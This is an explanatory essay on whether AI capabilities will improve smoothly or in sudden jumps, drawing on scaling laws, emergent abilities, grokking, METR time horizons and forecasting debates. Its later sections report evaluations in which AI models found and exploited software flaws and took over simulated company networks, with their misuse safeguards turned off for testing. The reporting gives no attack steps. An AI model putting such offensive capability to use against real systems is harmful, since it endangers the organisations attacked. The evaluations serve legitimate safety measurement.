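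Research on cultural transmission shows how a small improvement in individuals could have had a very large effect on groups. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*. The skill then passes through 1/(1 − *p*) people on average before someone fails to learn it, which is the same formula as for the nuclear pile. That is 10 people at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Slightly better copying lets a skill last much longer, which gives people more time to improve it and combine it with other skills.

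Ngo considered three explanations for why other animals never got this far. He gave 40% to the idea that culture only becomes useful once a species already has good memory, reasoning and social skills. He gave 45% to the idea that culture would have been useful earlier but didn't evolve, because its benefits go largely to the group while selection acts mostly on individuals. He gave 15% to the idea that cultural skills are too complex to evolve until other abilities are in place. Only the second explanation supports Christiano. The others suggest that abilities can improve quickly once the right foundations exist, even if someone has been selecting for them all along.

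However, AI can't repeat this step, because language models train on a huge store of human writing and so already have the shared knowledge that chimpanzees lacked. Future systems may share knowledge much better than people do, for instance by copying what one system has learned straight into the others. A contributor to *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, who considers shared knowledge the most likely source of the human advantage, doubts that this would matter as much as the original step did. Chimpanzees hardly pass on knowledge, so the human ability to do so was almost entirely new, while AI would only improve on it. If culture explains most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, the gap is weak evidence for a similar jump in AI.

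### One missing idea

AI might also jump from weak to strong in one step if general intelligence rests on one simple method and someone discovers it. AI Impacts lists some reasons to think the method is simple, including that evolution found it fairly quickly, but it also points out that jumps have been rare even though people have invented many simple things. We may already have the method in deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. In that case, further progress would mostly require more hardware and a lot of adjustment.

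In 2025 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argued in detail that language models will never become superintelligent and that a simpler, far more powerful way of learning has yet to be found. His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and he thinks it starts out random and learns almost everything it knows. The design of the whole brain has to fit into a fairly small genome, yet that one design was enough for people to invent farming, computers and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers do, but none has produced a program that can do what a cortex does, so AI researchers still lack at least one powerful way of learning.

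Byrnes guesses that the new method will go from looking irrelevant to producing superintelligence in two years at most, and he doesn't rule out this happening in a single training run. He thinks that once the method does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take no more than about 30 person-years of further research. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of a rapid takeoff through language models, puts the same stretch at millions of person-years. Byrnes also thinks one consumer graphics chip could be enough to train and run a human-level system, which would put the technology within reach of tens of thousands of groups.

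Byrnes thinks a weaker version of a brain-like system wouldn't have much impact first, partly because of language models. They became useful quickly because they imitate what people have written. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as a child does, and few people will notice it until it can do something that language models can't. By then, he argues, its makers will have solved nearly all the hard problems. To explain why nobody has found such a system yet, he mentions wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin, which people could have invented years before they did.

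His critics mostly doubt that the method would arrive in finished form. Early versions would probably be inefficient, and might need a thousand times more computing power than a brain to match a top expert. Companies with giant data centres could still run them, so AI would be automating large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Developers could also get something useful sooner by combining an early version with language models. The critics note that language models also have a simple core, which can be explained in about 30 pages, but turning it into today's systems still took years of work.

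Another objection is that evolution must have built the brain's method from parts that were each useful when they appeared, because natural selection keeps a change only if it helps straight away. But people copying the brain needn't add the parts in the same order. Engineers improved the steam engine step by step from cruder machines that worked, but someone copying a modern engine piece by piece may find that nothing moves until the last piece is in place.

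Byrnes challenges his critics to name a bottleneck that would let a system do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work. Inefficiency seems a reasonable candidate. He believes researchers will find most of the efficiency gains while the method still looks irrelevant, but they would have to do that work before the results attracted much money or attention.

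AI has also absorbed several new ideas. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the landmarks on the way to current language models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the design behind almost all language models) in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022, and long chains of reasoning in 2024. It mainly argues that needing a "new paradigm" doesn't put AGI far away, because the paradigm might be no newer than these were. The latest of these ideas, long chains of reasoning, gave OpenAI's first reasoning models a lead of about a year's progress, and DeepSeek caught up with one of them in four months. Christiano thought that even the transformer had not made performance graphs jump much, partly because it came before people started testing models on the tasks where it helps most.

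This record suggests that a new idea is more likely to bring a jump of about a year than to leave everyone else behind. But the record is short, and each of these ideas built on earlier ones, whereas Byrnes expects something that makes language models obsolete. He predicted this would take 5 to 25 years, so nothing up to late 2026 could have proved him wrong. But in June 2026 he withdrew his earlier description of language models as reaching a plateau. He now compares them to chess programs, which keep improving at chess but will never take over the world.

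### The predictions and the record in 2026

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on because both expected trends to continue in the near term. Yudkowsky said he expected business as usual until the world abruptly starts to end. But the two did take definite positions on a few points.

Christiano expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, to speed up programming a great deal before any catastrophe. He also expected hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on automating AI research and, eventually, trillions in both investment and revenue. Yudkowsky called this "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if coding assistants stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two.

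Anthropic and OpenAI now each take in billions of dollars a year from weaker systems. This is good evidence for Christiano's claim that AI would be very valuable before it became overwhelmingly powerful, and evidence against Yudkowsky's expectation that regulation would keep such systems from earning much, at least where the product is software. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky's whole view, since he also said that a large AI industry without AGI would surprise him only mildly.

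Christiano was much less accurate about speed. In 2021 he guessed that revenue from OpenAI's coding model, Codex, would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double every year. Even starting from $10 million in 2022, it would have reached only $80 million in 2025. By late 2025 the leading coding assistants had annualized revenue of several hundred million dollars.

Christiano's test on world output has not been settled. AI companies' revenue is still tiny compared with a world economy of over $100 trillion, so AI is nowhere near doubling world output. If AI's output keeps growing by much more than a factor of three each year until it rivals human output, the takeoff will count as fast by his definition, even if output never jumps.

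In 2023 Christiano suggested a way to score the evidence. Someone who expects a fast takeoff might think it equally likely to begin during any of the six tenfold steps in annual AI revenue between $10 million and $10 trillion. Once revenue passes $1 billion without a takeoff, two of the six steps are ruled out, and the odds should shift towards a slow takeoff by a factor of 1/(1 − 2/6), or 1.5. At $100 billion, four are ruled out and the factor is 3, which would take someone who started at even odds to 75% on a slow takeoff. AI revenue is already well past $1 billion.

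Byrnes rejected this way of scoring. He said his view doesn't imply anything about what language models will earn, just as the conservation of energy doesn't imply anything about how quickly tritium decays. He could accept that they might become as important as cars or the internet and still expect something different to cause the takeoff. Christiano replied that if language models transform the world first, Byrnes's AGI will matter much less for anyone planning ahead. Both points seem fair. The revenue so far is evidence against the view that weaker systems would be nearly worthless, but we can infer very little from it about a method that nobody has found yet.

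## Why can abilities appear suddenly in a model that improves steadily?

A developer can get a sudden gain in ability without any new method. By 2022, researchers had found dozens of tasks that small language models failed completely but larger models of much the same design could do, with little in between. Yet the loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, had improved smoothly as the models grew.

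### Prediction error falls smoothly

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss follows a simple formula, known as a scaling law. Given plenty of data, a model with *N* parameters has a loss of about (88 trillion / *N*) raised to the power 0.076, so doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only about 5%. They found similar formulas for data and compute. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. The formula can't hold forever, because nobody can predict text perfectly, so later versions add a constant for the error that no model can remove.

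The curve describes only well-run training. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small models with many different settings, such as how far each training step moves the parameters. They saw no scaling law when they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, but got an accurate one with 256. Larger models were less sensitive to the settings, with 28% of combinations coming close to the best possible loss at 134 million parameters, compared with 8% at 4 million. Some of the smoothness therefore comes from researchers searching for good settings and ignoring the bad runs.

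Individual abilities can be hard to predict even when a model's loss falls predictably. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the rest, scores fluctuated, showed no trend, got worse, or stayed flat and then rose suddenly.

### Abilities that seemed to switch on

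*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected examples of test scores that rose suddenly. It called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of short sums until the version with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train. Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as much compute before their scores rose.

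In another test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that its basic design was unsuited to the task. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much compute, later did better than guessing without the redesign they had suggested. Nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating smaller models' scores, which raised the worry that a larger model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning.

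Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. They found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring methods. One gives a point only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model rates the correct multiple-choice option highest. When they rescored GPT-3's sums by counting wrong digits, the jump became a gradual improvement.

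*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* also shows that, with more test questions, even the small GPT-3 models sometimes got a whole sum right. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time will more often than not score zero on a 100-question test, so a small test can hide early progress. The paper also creates a jump on purpose. As networks trained to reproduce pictures grew larger, their average error shrank smoothly. But when a picture counted as reproduced only if its error was below a cutoff, the larger networks suddenly seemed to acquire the ability.

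Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six of their tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already improving while the scores were still flat, but they noted that they could not predict from this when the scores would rise. Schaeffer and his co-authors said only that some reported emergent abilities were mirages, and did not rule out real ones.

### Fifty steps in a row

The same arithmetic applies to any task with many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task, the model completes a 50-step task with probability *p*⁵⁰.

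| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 50 steps | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 194 |
| 95% | 8% | 13 |
| 97.5% | 28% | 3.5 |
| 99% | 61% | 1.7 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 1.1 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to calculate how long a task a model can finish half the time. The length in steps is ln 0.5 / ln *p*, where *p* is the model's reliability per step. That is about 7 steps at 90% reliability, 14 at 95%, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length, so the exponential growth in task length that METR measures is compatible with ever smaller gains in reliability per step.

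Suppose a model's error rate per step halves every 3.5 months, in line with the recent doubling time of METR's task lengths. A model that starts by getting 90% of steps right would go from completing 0.5% of its 50-step tasks to completing 53% after three halvings, or ten and a half months. That jump is fast, but a developer who tests its models every few months would see it happening.

A short lead also gives a larger relative advantage on longer tasks. When the leader completes 53% of 50-step tasks, a rival 3.5 months behind completes 28%. On 200-step tasks, the leader completes 8% and the rival 0.6%.

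In practice, a model's error rate can rise during a task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 steps. This was partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, which the reasoning models tested did not do.

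When the researchers gave models the whole list of words at once and let them reason, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. By the simple formula, this fivefold gap implies error rates of about 0.01% and 0.05% per step. We can't infer much about GPT-5's usefulness from this result, since a spreadsheet could do the same sums, but it shows how a tiny difference in error rate per step can look like a large lead.

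The formula also does not account for self-correction. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of steps but learns to catch and fix 90% of those mistakes. Its effective reliability per step would rise from 90% to 99%, and its success rate on 50-step tasks from 0.5% to 61%, even though it would still make as many initial mistakes as before. Better checking could therefore cause a sudden improvement on many long tasks at once.

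### When users need the whole task done

Whether a jump in the score matters depends on how useful a partial success is. A translation with 95% of its sentences right is useful, so scoring it as a failure would be misleading. All-or-nothing scoring is appropriate for a payment, which is useless if one digit of the account number is wrong. In that case the customer experiences a real jump, even if nothing inside the model changed abruptly.

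But people can often use an unreliable model. A programmer supervising an assistant that is 90% reliable at each step has to intervene about five times in a 50-step task, and still ends up with finished work. Repeated attempts also help if each one takes little time and money and success is easy to recognise. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs can let a model fail 193 times before it succeeds. As the model improves from 90% to 99% per step, the average number of attempts falls from 194 to fewer than two, but the model was already useful at 90%.

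Neither remedy works if the model acts too quickly for people to supervise, or if a single failure has serious consequences, as when a hacker's first mistake alerts the defenders. In those cases, a model that is slightly too unreliable may be nearly worthless, so the threshold is most likely to be real there.

### Jumps that survive a change of scoring

Some jumps remain when researchers use a gradual score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice exams by the probability that models assigned to the correct answer. Performance still began to improve only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, treats a jump as more convincing if it persists when the score, questions and prompt change, and if researchers can find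 a matching change inside the model.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that chance plays a large part in whether a model gains an ability. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each model size they used 200 random seeds, which determine a model's initial parameters and the order in which it sees the data. At many sizes, the models split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed, even when the researchers scored performance on a gradual scale. The share that succeeded rose fairly steadily with model size.

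Researchers usually train only one model of each size. If one model happens to fail and the next size up succeeds, they may report a jump where other random seeds would have shown steady improvement. But Zhao and colleagues also found a real threshold when they varied the number of layers. Highly successful models appeared abruptly at three layers, far fewer than it took for most models of that kind to succeed.

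The researchers saw similar splits in Qwen2.5, a family of ordinary language models, after resetting part of each model and training it further on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some of the 80 runs of the half-billion-parameter model never learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer. When the share was above 20%, all of the runs learned to. A model three times as large learned reliably at 10%, so a larger share of exam questions made up for the smaller model's size.

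Abilities may appear suddenly because of attention, the mechanism that lets a language model draw on earlier words when it predicts the next one. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied saved copies of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size. In one test, a model saw the numbers from 1 to 9, followed by 1 to 8, and had to continue with 9. The probability it gave to the right answer stayed tiny for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Larger models made this jump earlier on average, and some of the smaller ones never did.

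The jump came when parts of the model learned to attend to the right earlier numbers. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version immediately gained most of the ability. These models are tiny by current standards, and nobody has trained a frontier model dozens of times to see whether its abilities depend on the seed.

The loss can fall smoothly even when abilities appear suddenly, because each ability affects so few predictions. Eric Michaud and colleagues hypothesize that predicting text consists of a very large number of separate skills, which models acquire one at a time. Suppose a skill matters for one word in 100,000, and a model suddenly goes from giving the right word a probability of 1% to giving it 90%. The average loss falls by ln 90 / 100,000, or 0.000045. Under the scaling law, the loss of Kaplan's largest model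 is about 2.3, so the drop would be 0.002%, far too small to notice. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss about as much as 2,600 such jumps combined.

### Grokking

An ability can also appear suddenly long after training seems to have finished. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a network of about 400,000 parameters on division in a kind of clock arithmetic, where numbers start again at 0 after 96. They used half of all possible problems for training and kept the rest for testing. The network got the training problems almost entirely right in under 1,000 steps, but showed little sign of solving the others until about 100,000 steps, and took nearly a million to master them. It had memorised answers first and learned the rule much later. The researchers called this late, sudden learning "grokking".

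Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what was changing inside a similar network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network learned a form of addition in which the count returns to 0 after 112. It treats each number as an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by turning through one angle and then the other. A full turn doesn't change the position on the circle, so sums above 112 also come out right. The network uses five circles at once, each with a different angle per unit, and only the correct answer fits all five.

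The researchers could then measure how much earlier copies of the network relied on the circles. For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network only memorised. From 1,400 to 9,400 it gradually built the general method, while its test results hardly changed. Between 9,400 and 14,000 it lost the memorised answers, and its test results suddenly became nearly perfect. Weight decay caused this loss. It is a common training rule that keeps shrinking all the parameters, and so favours whichever solution works with smaller ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes the process as a competition between the two solutions.

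In grokking, therefore, a sudden change in behaviour had a gradual cause. But Nanda and colleagues knew what to measure only because they had already studied the finished network, and even then they couldn't predict when the jump would come. A developer looking for early signs of a new ability would have no finished network to study and wouldn't know what to measure.

It is also unclear how much grokking happens in large language models. As *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out, these models usually go through their training text only about once, whereas the small networks were trained on the same few thousand problems thousands of times. When Nanda's network had enough training data, its performance on unseen problems stopped lagging behind its performance on the training problems, although both still improved abruptly.

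### Which tasks could matter enough on their own?

Smooth average progress is weak evidence against a jump on any particular task. A model that went from 0% to 100% on one of 40 benchmarks would raise its simple average across them by only 2.5 points. But most such jumps wouldn't give a developer much of a lead. Three-digit addition, for example, appeared abruptly in GPT-3, but calculators could already do it.

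A task could create a large lead only if it were extremely valuable by itself and doing it almost well enough were worth little. The candidate forecasters discuss most is AI research, which is valuable enough but consists of many tasks, including having ideas, writing code and interpreting experiments. AI can help with some of these before it can do the others, so its overall contribution should grow more smoothly than its score on any one of them. The exception would be if a single task that AI couldn't do was holding up all the rest.

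The leader would also have to benefit before its rivals acquired the same ability. Chance could help it, since two developers might train similar models and only one model might gain the ability. But the experiments with small models suggest this luck wouldn't last long. Larger models succeeded more reliably, and so did models of the same size that were trained more on the right kind of data. A rival that saw what the leader's model could do would also know which ability to train for.

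## Has the frontier of AI moved smoothly so far?

Between early 2023 and late 2025, the best available AI models improved fairly smoothly in general ability. No single step equaled more than about a year of earlier progress, although the pace roughly doubled in 2024. Since then, their skill at breaking into computer systems has risen more abruptly. The evidence on general ability comes mostly from the Epoch Capabilities Index and from METR's measurements of task length.

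### One scale for many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula for the S-shaped curve behind the index. For a model of ability *C* and a benchmark with difficulty *D* and slope *a*, the predicted score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope is steep if the questions are about equally hard, because a small gain in ability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most.

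The researchers collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and found the model abilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that best fit them. The formula doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit, so they set both by giving WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Their predicted scores on WinoGrande are close, at 83% and 93%, but on a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3, they would score 6% and 61%.

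The frontier rose in roughly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.67. One unit equals about 24 points on the public index, so the frontier rose about 13 points a year. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force ability to rise steadily over time.

Fitting the same data with two straight lines that bend in April 2024 gives a rise of 0.352 units a year before the bend and 0.689 after it, almost twice as fast. On the public index, Epoch AI puts the rise at about 8 points a year before the bend and 15 after it. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 154 in November 2025 was close to the value predicted from the faster trend.

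The bend is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ho and colleagues' method found an acceleration 38% of the time on average when they tried it on invented data that had none. But task length also began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024, and Epoch AI found a speed-up in several of the four measures it compared. A real acceleration therefore seems likely, at least in programming and mathematics. Reinforcement learning suits those subjects well because a program can check the answers, and progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

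### The length of task a model can finish

METR defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do software, machine-learning and security tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task, fits an S-shaped curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model takes, since it usually works several times faster than a person.

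*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR added longer tasks in January 2026 and found almost the same long-run doubling time, 196 days, though recent models have doubled the horizon in about half that time. METR also found that exponential growth fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a particular date.

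The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that a straight-line rise on their scale corresponds to exponential growth in task length, with each 0.55-unit increase multiplying that length by about 7.6. The agreement would be more impressive if the tests were very different, but both measures rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers.

A tenfold increase in the length of tasks an AI can complete doesn't always require the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's horizon was 4 minutes and o1's was 40, so most of that tenfold rise fell within the easier range. If Fithian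 is right, METR's chart overstates the progress of 2023 and 2024 relative to later progress, and so understates how much progress has accelerated.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in that work. He finds that the length of tasks models could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is a good reason to doubt that a 12-hour horizon means 12 hours of an employee's ordinary work, but it doesn't suggest that progress came in jumps.

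By 2026, models were reaching the limit of what the tests could measure. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR's November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, refers in its full title to the growing difficulty of measurement.

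### GPT-4 and the first reasoning models

GPT-4 is probably the best candidate for a jump in general ability. The Decoder calls it an outlier at its launch in March 2023, and it led Epoch AI's index for about a year. When Claude 3 Opus passed it in early 2024, the frontier had risen by only 0.07 units since GPT-4, while the average pace before April 2024 would have added about 0.34. If Claude 3 Opus was on trend, GPT-4 arrived about nine months early. This estimate is rough and hard to check against earlier models, because Epoch AI considers its index values from before 2023 highly uncertain.

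How far the first reasoning models jumped ahead of the trend depends on when the trend steepened. OpenAI's o1-mini came out less than three months after the previous best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the pace of progress before April 2024, that improvement would have taken about a year, so o1-mini was about nine months early. At the faster pace since then, it would have taken about six months, so o1-mini was about three months early.

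The smaller figure is a little unfair because the later pace includes the reasoning models themselves. A forecaster in September 2024 couldn't have known that the trend had steepened, and Ho and colleagues found that a straight line drawn then would have slightly underestimated the following year's models. Every model in their data that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, so the new method was followed by faster progress as well as an initial jump.

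### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations so that they could secure their software before others had similar tools. Anthropic said the model was a leap both in finding software flaws and in exploiting them (turning a known flaw into a working attack). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a clear jump only in exploitation.

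The review combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into a separate version of the index. On this version, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5.

Some people had seen little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI attributes this to the tests. Several comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, instead of the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners. Many of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, meaning that the best models scored close to the maximum, so the gap became visible only when harder tests appeared.

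Across 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws exceeded their 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. The organisations may have found more flaws simply because they searched more, since Anthropic's programme offered up to $100 million of free use. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget.

Results from curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, support this. Its developers had reportedly already run several AI tools over the code when Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. But curl may have had few flaws left to find. Epoch AI concludes that the practical gain in finding flaws is unclear, and that the model is probably better mainly at avoiding false alarms and judging which flaws are serious. Even this could matter a good deal, because people have to check whatever an AI reports.

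Mythos Preview looks less exceptional outside security. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argues that its general ability was consistent with the trend, given its larger size and the time that had passed, but that its security skills had crossed a threshold and become dangerous.

### From no successes to success every time

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In one range, "The Last Ones", taking over a small, weakly defended network requires 32 steps and would take a human professional about 20 hours. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April 2026, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, and was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed about 40% more steps on average than its predecessor, but a test that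 counted only complete takeovers would have shown an entirely new ability.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two models had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while a technical fault cut short one more. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

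The models had to obtain the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password for the research part of the network. They started with a connection to the network but no login details, and received no instructions beyond the goal. They formed theories about how the protected systems worked, designed experiments to test those theories, and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

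Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the conditions that made the test easier than a real attack:

- AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- One set of Windows defences, which helps to protect stored passwords, was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
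- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A setup error let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach internal services directly, without first breaking into the outer ones.

Because of the error, the result is weak evidence about whether the models can get into a network from outside. It is better evidence about what they can do once they are inside. AISI also regards the result as a minimum, since better tools, a larger budget or human guidance might have improved it.

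Other tests of the same models show a large gain, but one far smaller than a jump from 0% to 100%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a set of attacks on real software and hardware, and on CyScenarioBench, a set of attacks carried out from start to finish.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
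| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy, completed runs | 0% | 100% |

The contrast arises partly because Zero Energy is a single task that each model attempted many times. In METR's tests, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near the limit of its ability, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Models may therefore go from never solving a particular task to nearly always solving it while their average over many tasks rises gradually.

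Zero Energy is thus a real example of a threshold, but only for one network. Companies have different defences, so the number of networks a model can break into should grow more gradually than its success on any one of them. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks the newest models could perhaps break into some British company networks unaided, but he doesn't regard the test as proof that they can reliably defeat any well-defended organisation.

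AISI was surprised even though it had been tracking the trend closely. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, AISI had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months. Even with an accurate trend in task length, AISI couldn't have predicted when a model would solve the Zero Energy range, because nobody knew how difficult the range was for AI until a model solved it.

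### Why the record could mislead

A general index can hide a jump in one field. Ho and colleagues give each model a single ability score, but Claude models do better than that score predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. A single score is reasonable for judging general progress, but not for deciding whether a model has become dangerous in one field, such as security.

Saturated tests also make progress look smoother at the top, as they did when GPT-5.5 seemed to match Mythos Preview. The choice of new tests can distort the measured pace of progress too. *General capability*, an essay on the difficulty of measuring AI, points out that people design benchmarks around what current models can and can't do. It gives this as one reason to be suspicious of the 2024 acceleration.

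Limits on computing power can similarly hide abilities. For its estimate of 4.7 months, AISI allowed each model 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens. A tester who raises the limit may therefore see a sudden improvement even though the model hasn't changed.

Infrequent releases make progress look more uneven. If a developer's best internal model improves steadily by 15 points a year on the index, but the developer releases a model only every six months, the public will see jumps of 7.5 points, roughly the size of the jump to o1-mini. Gaps in testing have the same effect. In the spring of 2026, METR had no results for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so the next model it measured was likely to look further ahead of the last one tested.

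Evidence from unreleased models could settle some of these doubts. Mowshowitz concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress took a single step at Mythos Preview and otherwise kept the same pace. Anthropic's internal models fit a steady acceleration better, and METR, which had access to them, concluded that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Outsiders can't easily check this conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

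## When would more hardware, researchers or data produce a jump?

Progress could also jump if every developer is short of the same input to AI research, such as chips or a good enough training method, and somebody then gets it. In a research agenda, Dafoe lists this as one of several routes to rapid progress on many tasks at once. Others are that many tasks turn out to depend on a single ability, investment rises very steeply, AI becomes good at AI research, or a developer runs a huge number of copies of a system as soon as it has trained one.

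A shortage of one input matters most when the inputs are strong complements, meaning each is of little use without the others. Dafoe's example is powered flight, which apparently had to wait for good enough internal-combustion engines.

### When one input runs short

Suppose progress equals the smallest of three inputs, with compute at 8, data at 8 and ideas at 2. Progress is then 2. Doubling compute does nothing, because ideas are still the smallest input. Raising ideas from 2 to 8 quadruples progress, but raising them again to 16 adds nothing, because compute and data are still at 8.

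Real inputs can partly replace one another. A developer with few good ideas but plenty of chips can test a lot of mediocre ones, for instance. The table repeats the example with three kinds of average, each of which makes replacement easier than the one above it. (The harmonic mean is 3 divided by the sum of 1/8, 1/8 and 1/2, and the geometric mean is the cube root of 8 × 8 × 2.)

| How the inputs combine | Progress at the start | Ideas raised to 8 | Compute doubled to 16 |
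|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest input | 2 | 8 (+300%) | 2 (no change) |
| Harmonic mean | 4 | 8 (+100%) | 4.4 (+9%) |
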